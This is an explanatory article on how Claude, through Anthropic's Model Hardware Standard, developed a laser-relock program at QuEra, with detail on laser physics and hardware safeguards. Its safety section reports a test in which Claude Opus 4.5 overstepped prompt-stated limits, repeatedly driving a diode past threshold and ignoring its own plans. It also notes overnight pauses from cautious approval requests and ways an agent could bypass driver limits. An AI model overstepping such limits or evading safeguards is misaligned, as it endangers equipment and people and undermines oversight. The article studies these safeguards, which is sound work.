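# How Claude diagnoses and corrects laser faults in QuEra's neutral-atom quantum computer

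## What QuEra and Anthropic showed, and why the computer depends on its lasers

QuEra Computing, a company in Boston, builds quantum computers out of single atoms and controls them with lasers. In a press release of 27 August, QuEra (2026) reported that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, had written and tested a program that brings one of these lasers back to its proper frequency after a fault. The program usually takes a few seconds, while an expert needs minutes, and it succeeded in 99.3% of trials. Claude then tuned the laser's control system so that the frequency fluctuated less. The recovery program is ordinary software that runs without Claude, but the tuning still relies on Claude to pick settings, measure the result and pick again.

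Claude is a large language model, a program trained on text and images that answers requests in words or code. In QuEra's laboratory it worked as an AI agent, meaning it could use tools, check the result of each action and decide on the next one without a person prompting it at every step. Its tools were the laser's controls and some measuring instruments, which it accessed through the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a specification for connecting AI agents to physical devices.

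Claude ran experiments on a real laser while developing the recovery program, but its part in fault recovery ended once the program worked. No model makes decisions while the program runs, and engineers can read and test the code like any other software. In tuning, Claude's judgement remains part of the procedure. Claude changes the settings of a control circuit between measurements, and the circuit holds the laser steady, acting much faster than a language model can reason. Anthropic describes a similar division of work for MHS in general. In its description, when devices have to act faster than the model can think, the agent writes the commands into a code file and the devices carry them out on their own.

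### How a neutral-atom computer uses light

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer stores it in qubits, which can also be in a combination of 0 and 1 called a superposition. Engineers can build qubits from single atoms, superconducting circuits or particles of light, the three examples in Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026). QuEra uses atoms of the metal rubidium. The atoms are neutral, meaning they carry no net electric charge, so machines of this type are called neutral-atom quantum computers.

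According to QuEra, its publicly available computer, Aquila, traps rubidium atoms in a vacuum with tightly focused laser beams, known as optical tweezers. Light of a suitable frequency draws an atom towards the brightest point of the beam, so the atom sits at the focus and moves with the beam. One laser can supply many traps. Caltech physicists split a single beam into 12,000 tweezers to hold a grid of caesium atoms.

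A tweezer can only hold an atom that is already very cold, and lasers also do the cooling. Engineers set the light slightly below a frequency that the atom absorbs. To an atom moving towards the beam, the light appears to have a higher frequency, so the atom absorbs more of it and slows down. The equipment around the atoms stays at room temperature, according to QuEra's *Teaching AI Helpers the House Rules*.

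The 0 and 1 of each qubit are two energy levels of the atom, traditionally the lowest two, as Physics World's *Neutral atom quantum computers are having a moment* explains. To change the qubit, the machine shines laser light on the atom for an exact length of time. This operation is called a gate. For a gate on two qubits, the tweezers first move two atoms close together. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, counts this step among the main strengths of the design because it means that, in effect, any atom can be paired with any other. A laser then drives the atoms towards a Rydberg state, an energy level in which the outermost electron is very far from the nucleus. Atoms in this state affect each other strongly. If one atom is excited, its neighbour cannot be, so the state of the first determines what happens to the second.

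All of this works only if the light has the right frequency, because an atom responds to light only near certain frequencies, and nobody can adjust those. A standard formula gives the size of the effect. If a laser is off by an amount Δ, the highest probability with which it can move an atom from one level to the other is

Ω² / (Ω² + Δ²)

where Ω is the rate at which a perfectly tuned laser of the same strength would drive the change. With no offset the probability is 1. At an offset equal to Ω it is one half, and at ten times Ω it is about 1%, so the atom hardly notices the laser. Much smaller offsets also do harm, since each one leaves the qubit a little away from the state that the programmer intended, and the errors build up from gate to gate.

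The offset the atoms can tolerate depends on the operation. QuEra's *AI Laser Locking for Quantum Computers*, a technical post on the company's blog, gives an illustrative figure of ±1 kHz or better for the lasers that drive its most demanding qubits. A kilohertz is a thousand cycles per second. Light at 780 nanometres, which rubidium absorbs strongly, has a frequency of about 384 trillion cycles per second, so the tolerance is less than three parts in a trillion.

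A neutral-atom quantum computer needs several lasers because cooling, trapping and Rydberg excitation need different wavelengths. QuEra has advertised a job that requires experience with titanium-sapphire lasers, diode lasers and fibre amplifiers. Claude worked on a titanium-sapphire laser, which engineers can tune over a wide range of wavelengths.

### Feedback, lock and lock loss

No laser keeps its frequency within a few parts in a trillion by itself. Vibration and changes in temperature and air pressure continually shift it. Engineers correct these shifts with feedback, which works like the cruise control in a car. Cruise control measures the car's speed, compares it with the speed the driver chose, and opens or closes the throttle to reduce the difference. It can hold that speed on a gentle hill, but if the hill is too steep for the engine, the car slows down even with the throttle fully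 open.

A laser is usually compared with a reference cavity, a stable pair of mirrors between which light builds up only at certain frequencies. A detector measures how far the laser is from one of these frequencies, and a circuit corrects the difference. *A High-Power Clock Laser Spectrally Tailored for High-Fidelity Quantum State Engineering* (2025), a physics paper on a laser for controlling atoms, describes this as the typical arrangement. Because there is a delay between sensing an error and correcting it, even the best systems can counter fluctuations only up to a few million cycles per second.

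A laser is locked when feedback holds it at its target frequency. Lock loss is the failure of that feedback, which can happen when a disturbance pushes the laser further than the feedback can correct. Unlike a car that regains its speed after a hill, a laser can stay at the wrong frequency after the disturbance has passed. Someone or something then has to relock it, which means bringing it back to the target frequency and restarting the feedback.

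### What a lock loss costs: Aquila and Libra

When the lock fails, the computer stops. For the harder cases, QuEra used to depend on one expert who knew the lasers and the order of the recovery steps. If the failure came at night, that expert had to drive to the laboratory. How serious the interruption is depends on what the computer was doing.

Laser faults do less harm on Aquila, which QuEra and AWS launched in 2022 on Amazon Braket, a service through which customers use quantum computers over the internet. Aquila has 256 qubits and is an analog machine. It shines light on the array in a pattern the customer has chosen, and the atoms evolve together, rather than going through a list of gates. If a laser loses its lock, the current job fails or waits, and the queue behind it stalls until the laser is locked again. This inconveniences customers, but the jobs are short and the operator can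 run the failed one again.

Aquila was already reliable before Claude was involved. QuEra had for years relocked its lasers automatically after common disturbances, and it reports uptime above 99% for the machine. At that rate, downtime from all causes, including lock losses, totals less than about 88 hours a year. The pilot with Claude dealt with rarer, more severe failures that had resisted automation because recovery depended on an expert's judgement rather than a fixed sequence of steps.

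The stronger reason for the work is Libra, a computer that QuEra is developing and that AWS plans to offer on Braket by 2028. It should carry out one million operations on hundreds of logical qubits. A logical qubit spreads the information of one qubit over many atoms, so the machine can find and repair errors during the computation. This works well for scattered errors in a few atoms, but a laser that drifts off its frequency can disturb every atom it shines on at once, which is much harder to repair. In a computation that lasts hours or days, a lock loss near the end could corrupt the result and waste the whole run.

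QuEra says each generation of its computers has more lasers than the last, which raises the chance that at least one will be out of lock at any given time. As a hypothetical example, if each laser held its lock 99.9% of the time and failures were independent, ten lasers would all be locked 99% of the time, and fifty lasers only 95%. QuEra also wants to install computers at customers' sites, such as national laboratories, which may not have a laser specialist on hand.

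Reliable relocking would remove only one of the obstacles to this. The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process* points out that the pilot covered a single subsystem and does not show that a whole quantum computer can maintain itself. QuEra expects the method to work on other subsystems but has given no test results for them.

### From the pilot to a live computer

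QuEra deployed MHS in the spring of 2026. The experiments took place on a testbed, a dedicated laser set-up in a working laboratory. AWS and QuEra made their plans for Libra public on 15 June, the date of *AWS and QuEra lay out roadmap to fault-tolerant quantum computing* (Wheatley, 2026). On 27 August, Anthropic opened MHS to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers as a research preview, and QuEra announced its laser results the same day. Forlini (2026) covered the launch for Fortune in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* and named QuEra among the partners.

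Nearly everything known about the pilot comes from four documents. QuEra wrote a press release, which gives the main results, and a technical post, which explains in more detail how the laser behaves and how the tuning works. Anthropic wrote the announcement of MHS, which has two sentences on the pilot. The fourth is a case study on Anthropic's website. According to *Model Hardware Standard*, a review of the launch by the Italian technology company noze, the partners wrote their own case studies, so this one is also QuEra's account.

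Both companies gain from a good result, since QuEra sells quantum computers and Anthropic sells access to Claude. The press coverage does little to verify their claims, because The Quantum Insider took its figures from QuEra's press release and the news site eWeek reported the same figures. The case study does report failures, which makes it more credible. According to noze's summary, Claude could not diagnose problems in the physical hardware, and some experiments sat idle all night because Claude was waiting for a person to approve a step.

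The sources differ on where the work took place. Anthropic writes that QuEra gave an agent control over parts of the laser system "inside its quantum machines", which a reader could take to mean computers in service. QuEra's technical post places the work on the testbed and describes the system as "headed for live machines next". noze writes that the program already runs in production. QuEra's account deserves the most trust, because QuEra ran the pilot and would have had good reason to announce a live deployment if there had been one. Gonzales (2026) likewise reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls* (eWeek, 31 August) that the program had run on the testbed and that QuEra was aiming to put it on live quantum processors.

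It is unclear whether QuEra has since taken that step. The later news concerns other uses of AI. In October Anthropic published quantum circuits that Claude had designed in a project with Mikhail Lukin, a Harvard physicist who is also QuEra's chief science officer. On 23 November QuEra (2026) announced that it was joining a $12 million Harvard-led project with the US Department of Energy to design error correction with the help of AI. A QuEra job advert, Chicago Quantum Exchange's *Laser Systems Engineer*, mentions AI agents for "autonomous laser locking" as part of the work, but it is undated and may be older than the pilot. The safest reading is that the recovery program has worked on one testbed and that its record on a computer with paying customers is unknown.

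## Which laser settings are adjusted, and how a lock is lost

A birefringent filter, an etalon and a mirror on a piezo set the frequency of the titanium-sapphire laser on QuEra's testbed. QuEra describes them as stacked layers, because no single control is precise enough alone. The company has published almost no numbers for them. Figures that physicists have published for other titanium-sapphire lasers show the scale of the problem, though QuEra's laser may differ.

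### Cavity modes

A titanium-sapphire laser contains a sapphire crystal with a little titanium in it. A second laser, usually green, supplies the crystal with energy so that it can amplify red and infrared light. Mirrors send this light through the crystal repeatedly, and it grows stronger until it forms a steady beam. In many of these lasers the mirrors form a ring, and the light travels round it in one direction. *High-power, low-phase-noise, frequency-agile laser system for delivering fiber-noise-cancelled pulses* (DeRose, Deshpande and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built from two titanium-sapphire lasers to control strontium atoms, and gives the tuning range of this type of laser as more than 100 nanometres (nm).

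The crystal can amplify light anywhere in that range, but the ring of mirrors, called the laser cavity, sustains only certain frequencies. Light that has gone once round the cavity must arrive in step with the light that is setting out, crest on crest. Otherwise the waves cancel over many trips. They stay in step only if a whole number of wavelengths fits into the round trip, so the possible frequencies are

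ν = N × c / L

where N is a whole number, c is the speed of light and L is the length of the round trip. (Light travels more slowly in glass and crystal, so these count as longer than they are.) Each of these frequencies is a mode, and neighbouring modes are c/L apart.

*Etude du couplage optomecanique dans une cavite de grande finesse*, a French work on the tiny movements of a mirror, describes a titanium-sapphire laser with a cavity 1.6 metres long and modes 187 megahertz (MHz, millions of cycles per second) apart, as the formula predicts. The formula also holds for much bigger rings of other types. *Stabilizing the free spectral range of a large ring laser* (2024) describes a square laser with sides of about 3.5 metres. Its round trip of 14 metres should give a spacing of 21.4 MHz, and the measured value was 21.42 MHz.

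Near 800 nm, a tuning range of 100 nm covers about 47 trillion cycles per second. A cavity 1.6 metres long therefore has about 250,000 modes within the crystal's range, and the laser has to run on one of them.

### The birefringent filter, the etalon and the piezo

The birefringent filter makes the first and roughest selection of wavelength. It consists of one or more thin crystal plates that change the polarisation of light (the direction in which its electric field vibrates) by an amount that depends on the wavelength. Light near certain wavelengths leaves the plates with its polarisation intact, while other light loses some power on every trip through the cavity because tilted surfaces reflect part of it away. Turning the plates can shift the wavelength with the lowest loss across the laser's whole range. In the commercial laser described in *Quantum correlations by four-wave-mixing in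 atomic vapor. Theory and Experiments* (2011), the filter changes the laser's frequency in jumps of 225 gigahertz (GHz, billions of cycles per second), or about half a nanometre in wavelength. The filter is the slowest of the three controls because its plates have to be turned mechanically.

An etalon is a thin plate of glass, or a pair of reflecting surfaces a fixed distance apart. Light bouncing between the two faces reinforces itself at evenly spaced frequencies, and the etalon transmits nearly all the light at those frequencies. These transmission peaks are further apart in a thinner etalon. Tilting the commercial laser's half-millimetre-thick etalon tunes the laser to frequencies between the 225 GHz jumps. The laser in *Etude du couplage optomecanique dans une cavite de grande finesse* has two etalons, a thin one with peaks 150 GHz apart and one about 8 millimetres thick with peaks 19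 GHz apart.

Even 19 GHz spans about a hundred modes of that cavity, so the etalon cannot block all but one. It gives one mode slightly less loss than the modes beside it. All the modes draw on the same energy stored in the crystal, so this small advantage is enough for that mode to take nearly all of it.

The advantage lasts only while the etalon's peak stays centred on the mode, so many lasers use a separate feedback loop to keep it there. The loop shakes the etalon very slightly. If the peak is off centre, the shaking makes the laser's brightness flicker in proportion to the error, and a circuit uses the flicker to correct the etalon. DeRose and colleagues saw the shaking in their measurements as a spike of laser noise at 19,000 cycles per second. The correction has to be slower than the shaking because the circuit needs several shakes to measure the error.

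The third control, the piezo, expands when a voltage is applied to it. It carries one of the cavity mirrors, so changing the voltage changes L and shifts every mode smoothly. Shifting a laser with a 1.6-metre cavity by one kilohertz means changing the round trip by about four trillionths of a metre, a small fraction of the width of an atom.

It is hard to get both long range and high speed from one piezo, so laser builders often use two. In the lasers of DeRose and colleagues, the slower piezo covers 25 GHz and the faster one 80 MHz. *A tunable low-drift laser stabilized to an atomic reference* (2016) describes a similar division in another titanium-sapphire ring laser. Three large piezo rings correct fluctuations of up to several hundred cycles per second, and a small mirror on a fast piezo, with a mechanical resonance above 50,000 cycles per second, corrects faster ones. The laser in *A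 1 W injection locked cw titanium:sapphire laser* could tune over about 8 GHz with a single piezo mirror. DeRose and colleagues added modulators outside the laser for corrections faster than any piezo can make.

On a long sweep, the etalon has to follow the moving mode. If it falls behind by more than about half the mode spacing, a neighbouring mode has lower loss and the laser can hop to it. *Titanium:Sapphire-on-insulator for broadband tunable lasers and high-power amplifiers on chip* (2023) reports that a laser on a chip tuned over 36.4 GHz without a hop, matching commercial titanium-sapphire lasers.

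QuEra likewise describes the birefringent filter as the coarse layer with the widest range, the etalon as a finer comb on top of it, and the piezo as smooth, continuous and the fastest of the three. QuEra uses "mode" loosely, for any frequency at which one of the filters lets the laser settle, so a "wrong mode" in its account could be the next mode of the cavity or one several hundred gigahertz away.

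### What a kilohertz means as a wavelength

QuEra gives its tolerance both as a frequency and as a wavelength. For small changes the two are related by

Δλ = λ² × Δν / c

where λ is the wavelength, Δν the change in frequency and Δλ the matching change in wavelength. For one kilohertz at 800 nm, this gives (800 × 10⁻⁹ m)² × 1,000 Hz / (3 × 10⁸ m/s), which is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, or 2 × 10⁻⁹ nm. A proton is roughly 800 times wider.

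QuEra equates ±1 kHz with about ±0.000000001 nm, half the calculated value. This conversion would be correct for green light near 550 nm, but QuEra describes its laser as infrared. The company labels both numbers as illustrative and has probably rounded the wavelength figure to the nearest power of ten.

noze, summarising QuEra's case study, reports that the laser must hold its frequency to roughly one part in a trillion. At 800 nm, that is about 375 hertz. This is stricter than one kilohertz by a factor of nearly three, but the figures do not conflict, because QuEra wrote "±1 kHz or better" and both are round numbers. A more serious gap is that neither figure comes with a time span. A laser can stay within a kilohertz for a thousandth of a second and still drift much further over an hour.

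The same formula puts the ranges of the controls on one scale. Only the last row comes from QuEra.

| Interval | Frequency | Wavelength near 800 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Jump of the birefringent filter, *Quantum correlations by four-wave-mixing in atomic vapor. Theory and Experiments* | 225 GHz | 0.48 nm |
| Range of the slower piezo, DeRose and colleagues | 25 GHz | 0.05 nm |
| Peak spacing of the thick etalon, *Etude du couplage optomecanique dans une cavite de grande finesse* | 19 GHz | 0.04 nm |
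| Mode spacing of the 1.6-metre cavity in the same work | 187 MHz | 0.0004 nm |
| Range of the faster piezo, DeRose and colleagues | 80 MHz | 0.0002 nm |
| Illustrative tolerance, QuEra | 1 kHz | 0.000000002 nm |

One jump of the birefringent filter is 225 million times the tolerance, so the filter can move the laser across its whole range but is far too coarse to hold it on target. The piezo is fine enough to hold the laser there, but it cannot bring the laser back from far away.

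### How a reference cavity produces an error signal

The feedback circuit needs a voltage that shows both the size and the direction of the laser's frequency error. The light that passes through the reference cavity is brightest when the laser matches one of the cavity's resonant frequencies, or resonances. It dims equally whether the laser's frequency is slightly too high or too low, so measuring this light does not give the direction of the error.

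Pound-Drever-Hall locking is the standard solution to this problem. A modulator varies the phase of the laser beam at a radio frequency, which adds two weak components to the light, one just above the laser's frequency and one just below. In *A tunable low-drift laser stabilized to an atomic reference*, they lie 91 MHz to either side. When the beam reaches the reference cavity, the two added components are too far from the resonance to enter, so they reflect off it. The main light enters, and some of it leaks back out with a phase shift that depends on which side of the resonance the laser is on.

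All the returning light reaches a detector, where the main light and the added components interfere and produce a beat at the modulation frequency. The electronics compare this beat with the original modulation to produce the error signal, a voltage that is zero at the resonance, positive on one side and negative on the other. Close to the resonance, the voltage is proportional to the error. In the same laser, a controller sends corrections to the two sets of piezos based on both the present error and the error accumulated over time.

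The signal is useful only over the narrow range where voltage and error are proportional. According to Red Pitaya, a maker of laboratory electronics, a strong shock can push the laser out of this range, leaving the feedback without a reliable signal. Operators traditionally had to sweep the piezo by hand until they found the resonance again.

QuEra has not confirmed that it uses Pound-Drever-Hall locking, and its technical post and press release mention neither the method nor a reference cavity. According to noze, the case study reports the remaining error in millivolts, and Claude later tuned twelve feedback parameters to reduce it. These details are consistent with a Pound-Drever-Hall error signal, but other locking methods also produce a voltage.

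### Why the laser also needs an absolute wavelength reference

A reference cavity has many resonances, and the error signal looks much the same at each one. After a hop, the feedback can therefore lock the laser to the wrong resonance, which is called a wrong-mode lock. The error is then small and the light passing through the cavity is bright, but the laser is too far from its target frequency to be useful for controlling the atoms. If the cavity's two mirrors are 10 centimetres apart, the resonances are 1.5 GHz apart, so the laser is off by at least that much.

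When a mode hop is unlikely, a laser can be relocked using only the signal from its cavity. The compact laser in *A Field-Deployable 2U Ultra-Stable Laser with Sub-Hertz Linewidth* (2026) relocks itself by sweeping a piezo until the light through its cavity exceeds a set brightness, then restarting the feedback. The median relock time was 1.14 seconds in about 100 trials. This works as long as the first bright resonance in the sweep is the right one. After a mode hop, it may be the wrong one, which can't be detected from brightness alone.

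A wavemeter can show which resonance the laser is on because it measures the wavelength itself. It cannot replace the reference cavity, however. According to *A self-injection locked DBR laser for laser cooling of beryllium ions* (2018), wavemeters are precise to about a megahertz at best and can drift if they aren't calibrated often. A megahertz is a thousand times QuEra's illustrative tolerance, but that precision is enough to distinguish resonances 1.5 GHz apart.

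Builders of other quantum computers combine a wavelength meter with a reference cavity for this reason. Chen, Kim and colleagues built lasers for a computer that uses electrically charged atoms, and compared the light with both. Their system automatically kept the lasers stable to better than a megahertz for days. QuEra also requires a check against an "absolute wavelength reference" before a recovery counts as a success, though it does not name the instrument.

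### A mode hop, step by step

QuEra explains mode hops by comparing the laser to a ball on a see-saw with dips in its surface. The ball's position represents the laser's frequency, the tilt represents the setting of a control, and each dip represents a frequency at which the laser can settle.

If something jolts the table under the laser, the mirrors move and the frequency swings away from its target. The piezo compensates until it reaches the end of its range. The filters then give a different mode the lowest loss, and that mode takes over the energy in the crystal. When the shaking stops, the laser is steady again, but at the wrong frequency.

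QuEra points out that putting the control back where it was doesn't fix the problem. When the see-saw is level again, the ball stays in the wrong dip because a ridge separates it from the right one.

Two effects can create such a ridge in a real laser. The mode already running uses up energy in the crystal, leaving less for other modes to start. An etalon with its own feedback loop also stays centred on whichever mode is running, so if the laser is in the wrong mode, the etalon helps keep it there. QuEra does not say whether either effect explains what happens on its testbed.

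The size of the hop determines which controls can undo it. In a laser with the figures in the table, a hop to the next cavity mode would be 187 MHz. That is beyond the faster piezo's range but well within the slower one's, so the slower piezo could bring the laser back to its target frequency. A hop of 225 GHz is nine times the slower piezo's range, so only a coarser control can reverse it.

That control has to move further than its old position. The ball crosses the ridge out of a dip only when the see-saw tilts more steeply than the side of the dip, which is the threshold QuEra describes. With less tilt, the ball shifts a little and rolls back as soon as the see-saw is level. But if the dips are alike, a tilt that frees the ball from the wrong dip will also carry it through the right one, so the control has to ease off quickly as the ball arrives.

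For the laser, this means turning the birefringent filter past the point where the wrong mode loses its advantage, then quickly returning it to a setting that favours the target mode. The etalon and piezo can then make finer corrections, and the absolute reference shows whether the laser has reached the right wavelength. QuEra calls the procedure a titanium-sapphire mode-hop recovery.

Physicists had automated a related procedure on a simpler laser ten years earlier. *A low maintenance Sr optical lattice clock* (2016) describes diode lasers in which the electric current is the coarser control. If the piezo feedback cannot undo a hop, the software sweeps the piezo and monitors the laser's frequency. It then steps the current to move the laser's hop-free range towards the wanted wavelength, and restarts the piezo lock. QuEra's laser has two coarser controls to coordinate, the birefringent filter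 and the etalon, and changing one can alter the right setting for the other.

### What causes a lock loss

QuEra names several causes of a lost lock, which affect the laser in different ways: a blocked beam, vibration, electrical noise that disturbs the tuning, and small and large frequency hops.

A blocked beam cuts off the light to the detector, so the error signal disappears. The laser may still be at the right frequency, but a controller that responds to accumulated error can accumulate a small stray voltage as if it were a real error and drive the piezo to the end of its range.

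Vibration moves the mirrors, and a strong jolt can exceed the piezo's range. *A self-injection locked DBR laser for laser cooling of beryllium ions* lists a large shock to the table and a piezo at the end of its travel as reasons for an automatic recovery system. The piezo can also run out of travel gradually, for example as it compensates for slow changes in the cavity's length while the room warms up.

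Electrical noise acts on the controls directly. A stray voltage on a piezo moves the mirror just as a real correction would.

The right repair depends on the cause. Sweeping the birefringent filter after a blocked beam could knock the laser off the correct mode, and restarting the feedback after a mode hop could lock it to the wrong one. The recovery program therefore uses the instrument readings to select which controls to move. QuEra tested the program on seven types of fault, which the press release does not list.

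QuEra's technical post and press release also omit the laser's maker and model, its operating wavelengths, its cavity length, and the ranges and speeds of the three controls. They do not describe the instruments that measure the frequency, state whether a faster modulator assists the piezo, or give the threshold for the coarse sweep. Without these details, an outside engineer cannot work out how far the wrong modes are from the target, or how many a sweep might encounter on the way back.

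## What access Claude had to the hardware

On the testbed, Claude controlled precision hardware that QuEra values at roughly $0.7 million. The laser was exposed to people walking past and other ordinary disturbances, so it had accidental faults as well as deliberate ones.

Claude developed the control software on a laser set aside for experiments, though QuEra intends it for the lasers in its computers. A bad command could therefore damage expensive optics or waste a night, but it could not ruin a customer's computation. The press release, like Anthropic's announcement, can give the impression that Claude worked on a computer in service. In the release, QuEra credits Claude with the control logic for the laser system "in a QuEra quantum computer", and says a few paragraphs later that the experiments took place on a testbed.

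### How MHS connects an agent to a device

Connecting laboratory instruments is slow because each manufacturer has its own programming interface. MHS began as a response to this problem at HHMI Janelia, a biomedical research campus in Virginia. According to noze, one microscope there depended on seven programs from different vendors, which researchers had to start in a fixed order. Arco Bast of Janelia had the idea of keeping the state of every device in a single table in the computer's memory, where any program can read it. Adding a camera to the microscope used to take days and now takes minutes.

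The central part of MHS is the driver, software that translates between a computer and a device. According to Anthropic, every driver accepts the same small set of commands. A read command retrieves a value, such as a temperature, and a write command changes one. The driver also makes its device visible on the network in a standard format, so an agent can find it without a translation program written just for that device.

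An agent needs to know more than a device's commands to use it safely. Much of what an operator knows is in a paper manual or isn't written down. Anthropic gives the example of a robot arm's weight, which affects how the arm should move but may not appear in its code. Users add such facts to the driver as plain-language tags, or let an agent interview them about their equipment. The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, which settings an agent can change and which safety limits the driver will enforce. An agent that has never used the device can start from this file.

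Claude can send commands in three ways. The first is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside software. A device's functions appear to Claude as tools, each with a name, a description and fields for input values. Claude fills in the fields and gets the result back. The second is to type commands on a command line, as an engineer would. The third is to write a code file that chains many driver commands together.

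In Anthropic's own tests, Claude began aligning a laser beam by sending single commands. It adjusted the laser, used a camera to see how the beam had moved, and repeated this until it understood the effect. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with one command. QuEra's recovery program came about in a similar way, through a much longer series of experiments.

Engineers already had standards for linking instruments. noze names SiLA 2, which has existed for laboratory equipment since 2018, and OPC UA, which is used in industry. In noze's view, MHS adds a description of each device, written for an AI model to read, that includes the physical constraints and safety limits. Forlini reported at the launch that MHS works with any AI model, not only Claude.

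### One command, from Claude to the etalon and back

The following example is an illustration, with invented names and numbers. Suppose the laser has settled in the wrong mode, and Claude wants to know whether a slight tilt of the etalon would bring it closer to its target. The etalon's reference file might contain these entries:

| Part of the file | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| What the device can measure | Tilt of the etalon, on a scale from 0 to 100 |
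| What an agent can change | The same tilt |
| Limits | Stay between 20 and 80. Move by at most 5 per command. Do not move while the etalon's own feedback loop is on. |
| Note from an engineer | After a move, wait half a second before measuring the wavelength. |

Claude sends a read command and learns that the tilt is 47. It then sends a write command for a tilt of 49. The driver checks that 49 is within the range, that the step is small enough and that the feedback loop is off. It translates the command into the format used by the etalon's motor controller, and the motor tilts the plate. The driver measures the new position and returns 49 to Claude.

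Claude now knows where the etalon is but not how the laser responded, so after half a second it sends a second read command to the wavelength reference, which has its own driver. If the wavelength has moved towards the target, Claude can try another step. If not, it can go back.

If Claude had asked for a tilt of 95, the driver would have returned an error and the etalon would not have moved. A request for 60 would also have failed, because the step from 47 is too large. These limits protect the equipment, but they don't ensure that a permitted command will correct the fault. The driver would accept a tilt of 49, for example, even if it sent the laser into another wrong mode. The check against the wavelength reference guards against that error.

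### Limits outside the model

Devices in MHS declare three kinds of safeguard. Bounds limit the range of a setting, interlocks block an action unless some condition holds (for example, that a cover is closed), and emergency stops halt the device whatever it is doing. According to QuEra, the hardware interface enforces all three independently of the model, so a mistake in Claude's reasoning cannot loosen them. They should also apply to code files, because those consist of driver commands.

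Some emergency stops work without software. Agilent's *Emergency stops*, a page from the manual for a laboratory plate-handling robot, describes a red button that disables the motors by interrupting a safety circuit. A limit in a driver is weaker because it affects only the commands that go through the driver. An agent that could edit the driver, or reach the device through the manufacturer's own interface, could bypass the limit. QuEra's press release and Anthropic's announcement do not specify whether Claude could have done either on the testbed.

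Written instructions are weaker still, as an experimental physicist found in 2026. The physicist connected Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, to a power supply, a cheap red laser diode and a meter to measure its light. Such a diode glows faintly at low current and starts to lase, or emit a bright laser beam, above a threshold current. The physicist asked Claude to estimate the threshold without making the diode lase. The safety limit appeared only in the prompt.

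The physicist tried eight versions of the prompt in more than a dozen runs, and Claude made the diode lase in all but three, two of which were accidents. A warning that the beam could injure people's eyes made no difference. When the physicist repeated the warning in capital letters and allowed Claude to give up, the diode did not lase, but only because Claude had left the voltage at zero. Claude kept raising the current setting, up to 2.2 amperes, nearly 200 times the threshold, without investigating why the light stayed the same.

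Asking Claude to plan first did not help either. It wrote sensible plans with cautious steps and stopping rules, then ignored them. In these runs, its first step was between 20 and 100 milliamperes, when the threshold was around 12.

In the one run that succeeded on merit, the prompt gave the usual threshold range for such diodes (5 to 20 milliamperes), the right voltage, and a light level, 0.5 milliwatts, above which the diode was probably lasing. It also asked for a safe lower bound instead of an exact estimate. Claude raised the current by one milliampere at a time, took smaller steps as the light increased, and stopped when the light reached 0.385 milliwatts. In another run, Claude knew the 0.5-milliwatt rule but still crossed the threshold three times.

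The physicist concluded that a model controlling hardware needs either exact numerical limits in the prompt or safeguards outside the model. The run with three violations is evidence for outside safeguards, because a driver with a bound of 8 milliamperes would have blocked all of those large first steps.

Someone still has to choose the right limits. The physicist's software gave Claude a current range of 0 to 5 amperes, and in one run Claude went to 5. That range suited the power supply, but not the small diode connected to it. Anyone writing an MHS driver could make the same mistake by copying the limits from a device's manual without considering what the device is connected to. QuEra had an advantage because its specialists knew their laser well enough to set sensible limits.

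The diode test covered only one model and one kind of diode, with a single run for most prompts. Later models may do better. The test also included no hardware interlock, so its evidence against relying on prompts is stronger than its evidence for relying on drivers.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested MHS's own safeguards. They had connected a liquid-handling robot, a plate reader, a robotic arm and several cameras, which ran on three computers with incompatible interfaces. Writing the drivers and coordination software took about eight hours, while a typical vendor's installation takes several weeks. The team then deliberately caused six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. According to noze, the system blocked all six before anything moved.

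Six successes out of six are weak evidence. A system that missed a third of all faults would still pass six independent tests about 9% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the tested system missed fewer than 1% of faults, the team would have needed about 300 tests without a failure.

The choice of faults also limits what the tests show. In each case a piece of equipment was missing, misplaced or not ready, which software can detect before it starts. No test involved a laser, and none involved sending a harmful value to working equipment, which is the mistake Claude made with the diode. noze describes the six tests as the only published evidence of safe behaviour from the pilots, so there is no equivalent public evidence for QuEra's testbed.

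Outsiders cannot check the safeguards by reading the specification, because Anthropic has not published it. On 29 August, noze found no official public code repository, text of the standard, licence, compliance tests or written security model. The MHS projects on GitHub came from third parties reacting to the announcement. Anthropic plans to make MHS open source after the research preview and publish its findings as guidance on safe use. No release appears to have followed by early December 2026. For now, the public has Anthropic's general description and the partners' case studies. Carnegie Mellon intends to publish its drivers.

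### Human approval and the overnight pauses

According to QuEra's press release, its engineers set the scope of the work, reviewed every step and decided what counted as proof of success. They probably set the limits beforehand and read the logs afterwards, since Claude's experiments also ran overnight, when nobody was present to watch each command.

The criterion for success was especially important because Claude both wrote and tested the recovery program. A program that locked the laser to the wrong mode would have passed a test that required only a steady error signal. Requiring the correct absolute wavelength prevented this.

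The overnight pauses happened because Claude often stopped to ask for approval before actions it considered even slightly risky. noze quotes the QuEra team's view that an overly cautious agent is "preferable to one that is not cautious enough". This is reasonable on a testbed, where a pause loses a few hours and a damaged laser could be a much greater loss. But the pauses depended on Claude's judgement of risk, and the diode test shows that Claude can also underestimate risk. Requests for approval are a useful supplement to limits in the driver, but they cannot replace them.

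Approval can come from software instead of a person. QLab, at the University of Maryland, let an AI agent run experiments on a qubit made from a trapped ion, an electrically charged atom. Every command needs an authorisation token that matches its exact contents before it can reach the hardware. A person can issue the token, and does for highly sensitive actions. Otherwise, the agent's script first runs in a simulation of the hardware and receives a token only if every operation stays within preset bounds. Under these rules, the agent found a way to cancel magnetic noise from the power lines, which increased the time the qubit kept its superposition from about 0.18 milliseconds to about 1.5.

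A similar system might have kept QuEra's experiments running overnight. Its value would depend on whether the simulation reproduced a real laser's behaviour, including mode hops, well enough to reveal a dangerous command.

Claude also needed people because it knows a device only through readings, text and images, which is why it could not diagnose hardware faults at QuEra. The biotechnology company Genentech saw a similar problem when Claude operated a liquid-handling robot. Bubbles in a protein solution caused errors, and Claude retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred up more bubbles. Researchers had to explain the cause and tell it to move to a clean well and mix less, which it did for the rest of the run. No safety limit would have helped, because each attempt was harmless to the robot.

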